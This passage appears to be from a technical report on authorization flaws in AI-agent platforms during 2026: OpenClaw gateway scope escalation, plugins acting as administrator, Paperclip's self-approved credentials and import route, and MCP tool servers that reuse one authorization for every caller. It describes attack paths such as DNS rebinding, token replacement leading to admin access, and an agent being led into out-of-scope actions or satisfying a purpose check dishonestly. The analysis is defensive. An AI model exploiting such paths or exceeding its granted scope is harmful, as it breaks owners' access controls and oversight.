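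This flaw was nearly the same as the February one, except that the client logged in through a proxy instead of using the shared secret, and the February fix had exempted that path. Version 2026.5.18 was the first stable release with a fix, and the public record was published on June 12. Owners who could not upgrade immediately were advised to allow only people who should have the scopes they could request to connect through the proxy, and to restart the gateway after changing its proxy rules. A restart ends open connections and the authority stored on them.

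A related flaw let a paired device regain node access after its owner had revoked it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53843* (2026) describes a session that survived the revocation and kept the pairing scope, which let the device restore its access without a new approval. Version 2026.5.26 fixed the flaw. Closing the connection that uses a token doesn't end a device's access if another open connection can obtain a replacement token.

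### Why reconnecting is a weak point

Devices need to reconnect even when nobody is there to approve it, because phones sleep, laptops change networks and gateways restart, often several times a day. If owners had to approve every reconnection, they would soon approve without reading or give up on the system. In the June version of the pairing system for nodes, an unanswered request expired after five minutes, so a camera that requested a new command at three in the morning would have to repeat the request when somebody was awake. But every shortcut that avoids interrupting the owner also removes a chance for the owner to notice an odd request.

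The gateway also relies on earlier approvals. A pairing record shows that somebody once approved a particular device for particular scopes, but the device makes a new set of claims each time it reconnects. In both the silent local reconnect and the April node flaw, the gateway correctly recognized a paired device but wrongly treated the pairing as approval for more access than it covered.

The third weakness was that the connection paths had separate checks. Four of the repairs concerned clients that declared scopes the gateway had not tied to an approval, and they fall into a grid of two login methods and two kinds of client:

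| Client | Shared secret | Trusted proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Control UI | Trusted as an operator by design | Cleared without a device in 2026.3.22; unpaired devices fixed in 2026.5.18 |
| Other clients | Cleared without a device in 2026.3.12 | Cleared in 2026.3.31 |

Each fix closed the path that a researcher had reported but left a neighbouring path open for weeks. The approval function had the same problem when the chat command omitted the approver's scopes. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which expressly includes recovery, every path would call a single function that computes the grant from the server's records and returns nothing if it finds no record. A new login method would then have no privileges until its developer deliberately added them.

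Separate checks are sometimes justified. A browser behind a proxy, a phone with a token and a helper process with a password prove different things, so some code has to treat them differently. That code should only establish the client's identity and find its approvals. The gateway can then compare the request with those approvals in the same way for every client.

### The rules by autumn 2026

By September and October, OpenClaw's rules were much closer to that design. The pairing record limited what a device's token could carry, and an operator without a device identity generally kept none of the scopes it declared.

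For people who log in through a trusted proxy, the gateway combines several records. Let D be the scopes approved for the device and I the scopes that the configuration grants to the verified person. H is a limit carried in a header of the request, and C is the ceiling set by the person's role. After expanding implied scopes, the result is:

live grant = (D ∪ I) ∩ H ∩ C

Without a device identity, D is empty. An empty header removes every scope, but a missing header imposes no limit. For example, the owner's sister might log in on a phone approved for read, with a configuration that grants her write. The phone's approval and her grant together allow write, but if her role permits only reading, she gets only read. Her grant lasts for the session and doesn't change the phone's pairing record, so the next person to use the phone doesn't inherit it.

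On a gateway with named roles, operators who log in through a verified identity no longer receive lasting device tokens, so their clients must prove the operator's identity again when they reconnect. According to OpenClaw, such a token belongs to a device rather than a person and could bypass the limit on the person's role. If an administrator withdraws a personal grant, the gateway cancels work that relied on it, and restoring the grant later does not restart that work.

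The exception for internal helper processes remains but is narrower. A client keeps its declared scopes only if it uses a reserved client name, connects directly and locally with the shared secret, and is making internal control-plane calls. Remote clients, browsers, nodes and anything that presents a device token or identity go through the normal checks. Under the June pairing rules, a connection that arrives locally but carries proxy forwarding headers does not count as local, because a proxy on the same machine can make a remote client appear local.

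A program that already runs on the gateway's machine and knows the shared secret could still use the exception to state its own scopes. OpenClaw defends the exception by pointing out that it doesn't let remote clients or browsers bypass pairing. That defence is reasonable if the machine runs only the owner's software, but weaker if other programs on the machine can read the secret.

Another exception lets the owner make a browser an administrator without a separate approval. Running the dashboard command or completing the graphical setup on the gateway's machine issues a short-lived, single-use code. The code can pair a new browser or upgrade an existing one that holds the same key. OpenClaw's October rules do not allow this exception on the basis of shared credentials, a local connection or scopes chosen by the caller, all of which had helped clients become administrators in March.

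### How severe were these flaws?

Published severity scores for the same vulnerability differ, sometimes by a lot. The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns assessors' judgments into a number from 0 to 10. Assessors judge where the attacker must be, what access the attacker needs at the start, and how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the vulnerable system would lose. In CVSS version 4.0, they also rate harm to other systems separately.

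The severity scores differ most for the February flaw involving unpaired devices. The flaw has a score of 5.3 (medium) in its OSV advisory and 8.7 on Intruder, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, under the same version of CVSS. Both scores are based on an attack over the network by someone with limited access, and they differ only in the expected impact. The lower score is based on a small loss of integrity alone, and the higher one on a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

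Assessors disagreed on fewer points about the other flaws. OSV's *GHSA-x49q-fhhm-r9jf* (2026), a withdrawn duplicate, scores the March flaw in shared-secret connections 9.9 under version 3.1 and 9.4 under version 4.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, also gives 9.4. GitHub's advisory rates the backend-label flaw critical, but VulnCheck rates it only high in *OpenClaw < 2026.3.25*, where it assumes no harm to other systems and credits Peng Zhou with the discovery. VulnCheck also assumes no harm to other systems from the silent reconnect in OSV's *CVE-2026-35625* (2026). It says the attacker must be on the machine itself, whereas GitHub's advisory says a nearby network is enough.

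| Flaw | Lower rating | Higher rating | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired devices | 5.3 (OSV) | 8.7 (Intruder) | Size of the loss |
| Shared-secret connections | 9.4 (OSV) | 9.9 (OSV) | Version of CVSS |
| Backend label | 8.7 (VulnCheck) | Critical (GCVE) | Mainly harm to other systems |
| Silent local reconnect | 8.5 (OSV) | 9.4 (OSV) | Attacker's position and harm to other systems |

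The severity ratings are hard to reconcile, even within GitHub's advisories. In both the unpaired-device flaw and the shared-secret connection flaw, an attacker who has the shared secret can gain admin scope, but one advisory rates this as medium and the other as critical. Owners who chose what to patch by score alone would have treated two nearly identical risks very differently.

One argument for the low score is that OpenClaw's trust model already gives anyone with the shared secret full operator access over HTTP, so they gain little by getting the same access another way. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* therefore asks researchers to show that a report crosses one of the project's documented boundaries and does not depend on hostile people sharing a gateway. The project pays no bounties and mentions the volume of AI-generated reports, so it also has a practical reason to reject complaints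 about intended behaviour.

A read-only grant is still meant to limit what a device can do, however much the owner trusts the people in the house. An owner who approves a phone for reading has made a decision about that phone, and a gateway that lets it become an administrator breaks its own rule. GitLab's *GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83* (2026) makes this argument about a March flaw in which a caller with only write scope could change the list of people allowed to message the agent. Similar commands already required admin scope, so the report requested a missing check on an existing boundary, not a new boundary. It distinguishes this from a complaint that a "trusted operator can do things". OpenClaw fixed the flaw, which had a score of 6.5, in version 2026.3.24.

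The project's repairs support the reply, since it added checks on all of these paths instead of closing the reports as intended behaviour. The trust model still weakens the case for a high score where the attacker holds the shared secret, as with the unpaired devices and the shared-secret connections. It weakens the case much less for the May flaw, which removed a real limit on restricted users behind a proxy. Those users don't have the shared secret, and the advisory expressly excludes people who do.

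The silent local reconnect falls between these cases. The device's record limited it to reading, but the device also had the shared secret, which would have given it access to the HTTP interfaces without exploiting any flaw. An owner who wants to keep a phone read-only should therefore remove the shared secret from the phone after pairing and let it reconnect with its device token. If the phone has already stored the secret somewhere the owner can't inspect, the owner has to change the secret on the gateway.

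## Platform components that acted as administrator for ordinary callers, March to August 2026

Removing the shared secret from a phone closes one route to administrator authority, but the phone can also get it without making a false claim. Between March and August 2026, researchers described flaws in which a caller made an ordinary request and a platform component carried it out with its own administrator authority. Better checks on self-declared scopes would not have stopped this, because the caller declared nothing and the component supplied the admin scope. These flaws are confused deputy problems, and the platform's code takes the place of the compiler in Hardy's example.

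### Plugins with a built-in administrator

Suppose the household's calendar plugin needs to be notified when an event changes. The calendar company can send a webhook, a request made to a fixed address when something happens. The company has no credential for the gateway, so OpenClaw lets a plugin handle requests to such an address without the gateway's login. The plugin should then verify each request itself, for example by checking the company's signature.

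Plugins can also start subagents, secondary agents that handle part of a job. The code for this, new in version 2026.3.7, called the gateway's methods through an invented operator client. According to GCVE (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, the code gave this client administrator scopes instead of keeping the original caller's identity or a minimal set of scopes. Any scope check the gateway made on these calls therefore used the invented client's scopes. If a plugin's address led to this code, a stranger on the internet could send a request there, and the gateway would treat the resulting calls as an administrator's. Mondoo, a security company, lists deleting sessions, reading their data and starting the agent among the possible results. OSV's *CVE-2026-32916* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.2.

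Version 2026.3.11 passed the real caller, when there was one, to the subagent code. The change, documented in OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): propagate real gateway client into plugin subagent runtime*, also reduced a plugin's calls from admin to write scope at addresses where the plugin itself verified the sender. Calls at addresses where the gateway verified the sender could still run with admin scope.

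The first gap in this repair was requests with no client attached. GCVE's *GHSA-H4JX-HJR3-FHGC* (2026) describes a fallback that used an invented admin scope to delete sessions during such requests. The shortcut could exist because deletion is an admin-only method and a plugin may need to remove a subagent's session when the job is done. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, though, a request with no caller should carry no authority. Version 2026.3.25 tied deletion to the caller's scopes. OSV's *CVE-2026-35645* (2026) scores the flaw 6.1, since it let an attacker destroy or alter data but not read it.

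The same version fixed the second gap, which the March note had described as intended behaviour. If the owner's sister logged in through the trusted proxy with read access and opened a plugin's page, the gateway verified her login correctly but ran the plugin's calls with admin scope. Mondoo's *Gateway Plugin HTTP auth* says this happened whatever scopes the caller had. OSV's *CVE-2026-35669* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.7.

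Two smaller versions of the problem remained after that release. Vulners' *GHSA-MHGQ-XPFQ-6R66 OpenClaw* records that version 2026.3.28 still gave write scope to requests that only the plugin had verified. The project rated this medium severity and expected it to matter only for some plugin addresses. OSV's *GHSA-4f8g-77mw-3rxc* (2026), published on April 9, describes plugin pages that turned a proxy user's read access into write access, a flaw with a severity score of only 2.0.

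| OpenClaw version | Scope when the plugin verifies the sender | Scope when the gateway verifies the sender |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.3.7 | Admin | Admin |
| 2026.3.11 | Write | Admin |
| 2026.3.25 | Write | The caller's own, though read could become write |
| Rules by late 2026 | None automatically | Write by default |

The last row comes from OpenClaw's *Plugin maintainer reference*. By default, a script that logs in with the shared secret gets write scope on plugin pages, even if it requests a different scope. The script may get more access than it requested, but it could already have obtained that access, because OpenClaw treats anyone with the shared secret as a full operator.

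### One reset, reached through two chat methods

Resetting a conversation in OpenClaw archives its history and starts a new session. The direct method requires admin scope, so the gateway refuses it to a kitchen tablet that has only read and write scopes. But people can also type a reset command as a message, and sending messages requires only write scope.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27154 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) describes how a caller with write scope could reach the same code as the admin-only method by putting the reset command in a request to the agent. OpenClaw fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-32919, in version 2026.3.11, but the command still worked through a second method that accepts messages, the one for sending chat. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32062 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) describes the second flaw, CVE-2026-41371, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.3.28 by adding the same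 scope check to the chat method.

The chat command for starting a fresh conversation let the caller choose which session to reset, including someone else's.

An earlier flaw of the same kind shows how the scopes were lost. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26501 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) explains that the chat method ran typed commands in an internal context already marked as authorized. The code that changed the gateway's configuration checked for that mark and for settings that switch such commands on or off, but not for admin scope. The mark meant that the sender could use commands, but the code treated it as permission for whatever a command did.

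OpenClaw repaired these commands one at a time. Version 2026.3.7 fixed the configuration command, and fixes for the two resets followed over the next three weeks. GitLab's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* (2026) describes the same missing check in the command for editing the list of approved senders, and a related advisory on GitLab describes another command in the same class. In May, version 2026.5.18 fixed a route that the earlier checks did not cover. According to OffSeq's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff*, a client with write scope could run commands that needed the approvals or admin scope by sending them into a session whose replies went to an outside chat service.

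A single check inside the reset function would have covered both chat methods and the direct one, just as a shared check would have covered the gateway's login paths.

### Replacing another device's token

CVE-2026-32922 is often described, less specifically than in its advisory, as a way to turn a pairing token into full control of the machine. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes it in roughly this way, with a single call leading to administrator access and remote code execution.

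Suppose a household script has only the pairing scope, which it uses to approve read-only devices. The script asks the gateway to replace the laptop's device token with one that has admin scope. According to GitHub Advisory Database (2026), the gateway compared the requested scopes with those the owner had approved for the target device, but not with those of the caller. Because the laptop is an approved administrator, the request passes and the script obtains an administrator's token.

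The attack therefore needed a device that the owner had already approved for admin, which most gateways will have. Averlon's *GHSA-4jpw-hj22-2xmc* explains that running commands also required a connected node that could run programs. The attacker would use the new token to change that node's rules for approving commands. Without such a node, the attacker still became an administrator of the gateway. Averlon lists the flaw with the maximum score of 10.

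Version 2026.3.11 added the missing comparison. A caller can now issue a token only for scopes it already holds, so two limits apply at once:

- new token's scopes ⊆ scopes approved for the target device
- new token's scopes ⊆ scopes held by the caller

GitLab's *CVE-2026-42422* (2026), dated April 9, describes token replacement that could issue tokens for roles the owner had never approved for the device.

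The drawback of the second limit is that a script with only the pairing scope can no longer replace the laptop's admin token with an equal one, even if the owner suspects that someone has copied the token. An administrator has to replace it.

### Paperclip's self-approved credentials and weaker import check

Paperclip had the same problem as OpenClaw. It is open-source software for running groups of agents, which it organizes into "companies" with their own tasks and settings. Layani described three flaws in it in *Breaking the Paperclip* in August 2026. Layani works for Oasis Security, which sells access management for agents and so benefits from alarm about the subject, but Layani identifies the missing checks precisely.

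The most serious flaw, CVE-2026-41679, combined two weak checks. By default, anyone who could reach a Paperclip server could create an account without an invitation or a verified email address. The new user could then request a lasting credential for the command-line program. Paperclip required approval for the request but let the same user approve it.

The second weak check was on importing companies. Only an instance administrator, who controls the whole server, could create a new company directly. Importing a new company from a file had much the same result but required only the ordinary credential that users could approve for themselves. The file could also define agents and the commands that would start them. Once the new user started the imported agent, the server ran the agent's command with the server's own operating-system permissions.

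In this sequence, the server used its own authority on behalf of a user whom nobody had approved to use it. No step broke a component. Paperclip's feature for running commands worked as designed, and the user was a legitimate member of the imported company.

Version 2026.416.0 applied the same check to previewing an import and carrying it out. Importing a new company now requires an instance administrator, and importing into an existing company requires access to that company. Registration stayed open, and Layani describes no new requirement that a second person approve credentials. Claw Times, a news site, dates this version to April 16, almost four months before the report, so owners who updated promptly had the fix long before most people heard of the flaw.

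In local mode, Paperclip's server accepted connections only from its own machine and treated every request as coming from an instance administrator. As in the January attack on OpenClaw, a hostile website could get in through the victim's browser. In Paperclip's case, it could do so by DNS rebinding, in which a web address leads first to the attacker's server and later to the victim's own machine, while the browser treats both as the same site. Paperclip did not check the hostname in each request, and the fix adds that check. The project also restricted which kinds of agent an import could create and required approval for some imported agents. But local mode still treats any program on the machine as the owner.

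The third finding was that several routes lacked an adequate check. Paperclip labeled requests without a login as having no actor and kept processing them, so developers had to add a check to each route. One route returned the issues linked to an agent's run to anyone who knew the run's identifier.

GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Paperclipai/Server package* lists further cases in Paperclip. Any signed-in user could create access tokens for agents in other people's companies, because the route checked that the caller was logged in but not that they belonged to the company. An agent could edit its own settings to include a command that the server would later run. Paperclip also recorded approval decisions under whatever name the caller supplied, so a user could make it look as though the chief executive had approved a request, which damages the record that owners would consult after an attack.

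### What 470 advisories show about the gateway

Suwansathit and colleagues looked for patterns in 470 advisories on OpenClaw flaws, filed in three waves of 73, 150 and 247 between January 31 and April 15, 2026. They sorted the flaws into ten categories by the part of the system where an attacker would reach them, then mapped those parts to six stages of an attack, from first access to final damage. For selected flaws, they also compared the code before and after the fix.

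The gateway's connection interface had the most advisories, with 121, or 25.7% of the total. Seven were critical and 47 were high severity. The adapters that connect OpenClaw to chat services had 119. In an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories from February, the command allowlist had the most, with 46, and the gateway had 40.

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute much of this to trust decisions made separately at each place in the code that calls a sensitive function. Their clearest evidence is thirteen advisories about chat adapters that matched senders against the list of approved people by a name the sender could change. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, a stranger could adopt an approved person's display name and gain that person's access. Developers had written each adapter separately, and many made the same mistake. The Telegram adapter had an automated test confirming that it accepted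 usernames, and the fix reversed the test's expected result. The researchers argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all thirteen vulnerabilities.

The plugin and chat-command flaws fit this diagnosis well. OpenClaw's developers knew that a reset required admin scope, because they enforced it on the direct method, but they also needed to enforce it on every other method that led to the same code. Paperclip's import route is an example from a separate project, which suggests that the pattern isn't peculiar to OpenClaw's developers.

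The counts support much less. The gateway's 121 advisories mix browser flaws and stolen tokens with authorization errors, so they do not measure how often a caller gained excessive privileges. The paper does not state who assigned the categories or how they settled doubtful cases, and its detailed discussion of the gateway still uses the February figure of 40. One entry also looks misplaced. The paper cites an advisory numbered GHSA-g8p2... for a flaw in the agent's tools, but the project's advisory with that prefix describes the January token leak through the browser interface.

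Totals also depend on how trackers count advisories. Li and colleagues report more than 100 tracked advisories by April 2026 and note that other trackers had larger totals. One flaw can have several advisory numbers. A second advisory for the plugin subagent flaw, GitLab's *GHSA-phgf-3849-rgjq* (2026), appeared on March 31 and was later withdrawn as a duplicate. Severity scores vary too, as they did for the reconnect flaws. A flaw that let callers with write scope change administrators' Telegram settings scores 2.3 in OSV's *GHSA-767m-xrhc-fxm7* (2026) and 7.1 in the withdrawn duplicate, Corgea's *GHSA-394x-274p-mqc6*.

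More advisories can also mean that researchers searched harder for flaws. The number of advisories for the gateway tripled between February and April, while OpenClaw was attracting many researchers. A platform with ten advisories may be safer, or few people may have examined it. An advisory also records only that an attack was possible, not whether anyone carried it out.

### Derived authority never exceeds the caller's

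The repairs to the plugin, chat and token flaws come down to one rule: when a component acts for a caller, the authority it derives from that caller must never exceed the caller's own. For a single call, the component may use

- caller's scopes ∩ component's scopes

The owner's sister has read permission, so a plugin acting for her has at most that, and a plugin acting for the unknown sender of a webhook has no permissions because the sender has none. The household script has only pairing permission, so it can't obtain an admin token for itself or for the laptop.

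The rule would be too strict if it applied to everything a component does. Hardy's compiler needed its own licence to record usage statistics, because no customer's authority covered that. The calendar plugin may also need to start a short summary when the calendar company reports a change at night. In such cases the component is a principal in its own right, and the owner should approve its authority for that purpose. The component must keep its own authority separate from the caller's, so that a caller cannot choose how the component uses its own.

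OpenClaw has a plugin that offers administrator methods over HTTP and is off until the owner enables it. Its manifest declares that it will call control-plane methods, and OpenClaw tells owners to treat it as full operator access. The plugin has as much authority as the subagent code had in March, but the owner can see that authority and must explicitly grant it. The documentation also allows the plugin to run with no login on a private network, which makes anyone on that network an administrator.

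Layani's second rule from Paperclip is that equivalent operations must share an authorization policy. This is harder to apply than it sounds because someone must first notice that the operations are equivalent. It isn't obvious, for example, that importing a file can amount to creating a company and installing a program. What an operation creates or causes to run is a better guide than the name of its route.

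A server can follow these rules only while it has the caller's identity, and the outside calendar service never had it. When one agent delegates work to another, and the second agent calls a plugin on someone else's server, that server cannot access the household's pairing record.

### A token that each holder can only narrow

One answer is to send the limits with the request in a token that supports attenuation, meaning each holder can narrow its permissions before passing it on. Holders can't do this with an ordinary OAuth token, because only the authorization server can issue a narrower one. They can't narrow a signed JSON Web Token (JWT) either, because any change breaks the signature.

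Macaroons, a token design from 2014, let holders add restrictions to their tokens. A service needs the secret that created a macaroon to check it, so any service that can check one can also forge one. Biscuit, a later format, avoids this by using public keys, which let a service check a token without being able to create one.

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, builds the Agent Identity Protocol on Biscuit. A token for a chain of agents is a series of signed blocks. The first states who is granting authority, which tools it covers, a spending ceiling, how many times agents may pass it on and when it expires. Each agent that delegates adds a block with equal or narrower limits and a stated purpose. The server at the end checks all the blocks together. Prakash's example follows a research request through two agents to a search tool, and the household's dentist appointment could take the same path:

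1. The owner's software signs the first block. It covers reading and moving calendar events, with a ceiling of 500 cents, and expires in 30 minutes.
2. The main agent passes the job to a calendar agent. It adds a block that covers only moving events, lowers the ceiling to 100 cents and states the purpose. It signs the block with its own key.
3. The calendar agent calls the calendar plugin's tool server and sends the whole token in a header.
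4. The server looks up the owner's public key and verifies every signature. It checks that the tool is within the narrowed limits, that the token hasn't expired and that the agents haven't passed it on too many times.
5. The server moves the appointment. The calendar agent can then add a closing block that records the result and the cost.

If a stranger's invitation leads the calendar agent to try to delete an event, the server refuses because neither block allows deletion. If the agent adds a block granting itself deletion, the token fails verification, because a block may contain only what its parent allowed. The agent also can't remove the main agent's block to recover the wider limits, since holders can only add to the token.

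Like the Cedar policy, though, the token would let the agent move every appointment to next year. Prakash says the token can't prevent misuse within the granted scope. The main agent could have named the single event in its block, if the plugin supported such a condition, but it would have had to know the right event before delegating.

The spending ceiling applies to each token separately, and the server doesn't add up what the holders have spent. An agent with a ceiling of 500 cents could therefore give ten subagents 500 cents each, and every token would pass the subset rule. Prakash leaves it to the platform to track the total.

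### What delegation tokens cost

The tokens add little data or processing time. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, so a token with five delegations is under 2.5 kilobytes and fits in an ordinary web request. Prakash found that verifying one took less than a millisecond. In a test where both agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, extending and checking the token took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.7 seconds, or 0.086%. Prakash ran these tests on one machine, so the timings leave out delays on a real network, including the time to look up a public key on another site.

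Prakash also tried six attacks on the protocol's rules, 100 times each, and the protocol blocked all 600 attempts. Plain signed tokens stopped four of the attacks. The other two, which passed authority on too many times and left the stated purpose blank, succeeded because plain tokens have no rules against them. The comparison therefore shows that the protocol enforces its own rules, and repeating each attack 100 times adds little evidence. An agent can also easily satisfy the purpose rule dishonestly, since the server checks only that the agent has written something.

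The larger burden falls on the people who run the servers. Every tool server has to verify the tokens properly, because the tokens don't protect a server that skips the check. Prakash cites a scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. Agents also need keys of their own, and someone has to publish, replace and protect those keys.

The first version of the protocol also has no working system for revoking tokens. Like MCP's OAuth rules, it relies on short token lifetimes, in this case under an hour. An agent working overnight therefore needs a new first block every hour, but the owner, who has to sign it, will be asleep.

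The owner's signing key could be kept on the gateway, which is always running, but the gateway could then sign a first block for any authority the owner has. Its code would have to decide what to sign for each caller. If that code checks only what the owner could approve, and not who is asking, a caller with the pairing scope could again obtain an administrator's token, with valid signatures on every block.

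## Tool servers that authorize once and then serve any caller, March to May 2026

The household can inspect its own gateway, but it cannot see how a tool server on somebody else's machine distinguishes between callers, and many of these servers don't distinguish between them at all. In March 2026, Huang, Dai and colleagues examined the code of 6,137 MCP tool servers and judged 46.4% of them insecure (*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*). In May, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues contacted 7,973 servers on the internet and found that 40.55% offered their tools without authentication (*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*). Neither figure is the share of servers that a stranger could misuse.

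### One approval, used for every caller

In the household, the calendar tool server might run on a small computer in the hall, where several people's agents can reach it over the home network. On Monday the owner's agent calls it for the first time. The server opens a browser, the owner logs in to the calendar company and consents, and the server saves the resulting token in a file. On Tuesday the lodger's agent requests next week's appointments from the same server, which uses the saved token and returns the owner's calendar. The lodger doesn't steal a password, and the calendar company receives an ordinary request with a valid token.

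Huang and colleagues call this caller identity confusion. The server obtains permission for one caller, stores it as its own state and uses it for the next caller. This is another confused deputy problem, but a simpler one than Tymshare's, because the calendar server has only the owner's token and no information about who is calling.

The study describes three ways in which tool servers authorize calls:

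- **No check.** The server runs any call that reaches it.
- **One check, then reuse.** The server obtains authorization once, for example at startup, and uses the stored result for later calls. The permission is tied to the server and the outside service but not to a caller.
- **A check for each caller.** The server ties the authorization to a caller and requires a new one when a different caller appears.

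Only the last method keeps callers separate. A Slack server and a server for AWS billing data both used the second method. They logged in with powerful credentials at startup and used them for every call, so Slack and AWS could not distinguish misuse from normal work.

Huang and colleagues say servers authorize once and then serve any caller because a language model sits between the user and the server. An ordinary web application records who is logged in and can pass that information along with each request. A model is often another company's service that keeps nothing between requests, and developers can't rely on it to forward a user's identity. They therefore have the server ask the user for authorization once and save it, which also lets an agent work unattended. Huang and colleagues blame the developers' implementations rather than the MCP specification, which lets servers reuse an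 authorization without stating which callers it covers. This judgment is lenient, because the specification also left authorization optional.

### How MCPAuthChecker judged the code

A server can have a working login function but not call it before deleting a file. Huang and colleagues therefore built MCPAuthChecker, a program that examines each tool separately.

The checker first finds where tool calls enter the server's code. MCP developers register tools in many ways, and the checker detects seven of them using CodeQL, a system for searching a program's structure. It then follows each tool through the functions the tool calls until it reaches a sensitive operation, such as running a program, writing a file or contacting another service. Along that path, it looks for an authorization check and records whether the check runs at startup or on every call, and whether it depends on the caller.

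Reading the code does not always show whether a tool authorizes each caller, because its check may rely on a value set by an earlier caller's login. For tools with some authorization logic, MCPAuthChecker can start the server and call the tool through a proxy. If the sensitive operation succeeds without a prompt or a refusal, the checker treats the stored permission as having been enough.

Huang and colleagues found 2,846 insecure servers. In 1,279 cases, the server had no authorization, and in 242 it authorized once and cached the result. In 1,639, the server checked at run time but relied on state in memory or on partial checks that might cover only some calls. These counts add up to more than 2,846 because one server can appear under several types.

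The pure form of this fault is therefore uncommon. The largest group probably includes many servers that keep one login in memory for all callers, but it also includes servers whose developers omitted a check from one tool. The study is better evidence that weak authorization is common than that caller identity confusion is common.

Huang and colleagues single out developer tools as particularly concerning, with 52% insecure. But the breakdown by category covers only 5,400 servers, of which 2,554 were secure, and leaves 737 without a verdict. The 46.4% includes those 737 in its total and the 52% does not. On the same basis, developer tools do no worse than the rest:

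| Servers | Insecure, as a share of all | Insecure, as a share of those with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All categories | 46.4% | 52.7% |
| Developer tools | About 46% | 52.0% |

They still matter most in practice because they make up about two thirds of the sample and often combine several powerful abilities in one server. Popularity was no sign of safety either, as 43 of the 66 servers with a verdict and more than 1,000 GitHub stars were insecure.

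Separately, Huang and colleagues examined 87 widely used open-source MCP projects and found eight with authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server. Others had already reported similar faults in two of the eight, a third had a fix in its latest release, and the remaining five were in private disclosure. The resulting rate of about 9% is far below the rates above because it covers one severe outcome rather than every missing check.

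### Does a private server need to know its caller?

The 6,137 servers are published code projects. Most have few users; 85% had 50 stars or fewer. Huang and colleagues took them from two collections. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) built the first, described in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, by gathering entries from six online marketplaces and discarding about half as placeholders, inactive copies or otherwise of little value. The second, described in *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), held 56,053 distinct servers. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they got from these collections to 6,137 servers, apart from their choice of programming languages.

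Many tool servers are programs that the client starts on the user's computer. Padilla (2026) explains in *Exposed by Design* that such a server runs under the user's identity and other machines cannot reach it. Its only caller is the program that started it. Another program under the same account could usually read the saved token or start its own copy of the server, so a caller check would add little protection. MCPAuthChecker still treats these local servers like networked ones. The attack that Huang and colleagues describe requires a caller with remote access to the server, and they do not report how many of the 2,846 servers accept remote connections.

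A local server needs protection once it listens on a network port, even one limited to its own machine, since hostile web pages reached both OpenClaw and Paperclip through the victim's browser. The other exception is a client that serves several people. If a household's gateway starts the calendar server itself, requests from the phone, the laptop and the owner's sister all reach the server through the gateway. The gateway has to check each caller, because the calendar server can't distinguish between them.

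Vendors also disagree about what counts as a flaw. *Valid, But Never Issued* (Fogel, 2026), a report from the security company Pillar, describes a tool server for the monitoring system Grafana that used its own service account for callers who had presented no credential. Grafana's developers quickly added a token check, but they considered it an improvement rather than a vulnerability fix, and operators have to switch it on.

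Huang and colleagues tested MCPAuthChecker on 100 projects with 630 tools. It missed 7.7% of authorization checks in Python and 9.9% in JavaScript and TypeScript, with false positive rates of 4.2% and 4.8%. A missed check makes a sound server look insecure, so the misses probably inflate the headline figure, while the false positives reduce it. The test covers only whether the checker finds authorization logic. Huang and colleagues give no error rate for the final verdict on a server, which also depends on whether that logic distinguishes between callers. The live calls don't provide one either, because they go through one proxy and don't compare callers with different identities. A tool that works properly for its approved user could therefore look the same as one that works for a stranger.

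Other automated verdicts on MCP servers have often been wrong. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing scanners label 96.89% of servers risky, but that fewer than half of the alerts checked by hand were correct.

### Live servers in May 2026

Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem of local servers by studying only those they could reach over the internet. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidates. A script sent MCP's opening message to each candidate and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one that was not an MCP server.

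| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A fixed key keeps strangers out, but it becomes a shared secret if several callers use it. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) reports that some in-house company servers use one key for all callers. Some of the 29% may therefore fail to tell their callers apart, as the household's calendar server does.

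Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random selection were harmless tests or demonstrations. One was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that about 70% of the exposed servers in its data listed their tools to anyone, but only about 42% returned real data when called. Wiz, which sells cloud security, points out that many servers allow anonymous access by design.

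The rate also depends heavily on which servers a study includes. Padilla tested 414 servers in July and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the May study if servers with fixed keys are counted the same way. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached only 76 servers. Of the 56 hosted by Smithery, a company that puts its own login in front of its customers' servers, 53 required authentication, compared with 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. None of these samples covers every server. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 services on April 28 and over 21,000 eight days later, as its scanners found more, and 41.6% of the servers in one of Padilla's runs had disappeared three days later.

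### Nine flaws in 119 OAuth servers

Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at servers that do identify their callers, choosing ones where they could register a test client automatically. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised dynamic client registration. After removing duplicates, servers that needed no login, and those that failed or restricted access, they had 119. They logged in to each with their own accounts, reconstructed the exchange from the first request to the token, and looked for missing protections. They also altered some requests to see whether the server would still accept them. All 119 servers had at least one flaw.

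| Missing or weak check | Servers | Share of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the return address a new client may register | 114 | 95.8% |
| Require PKCE in its secure form | 81 | 68.1% |
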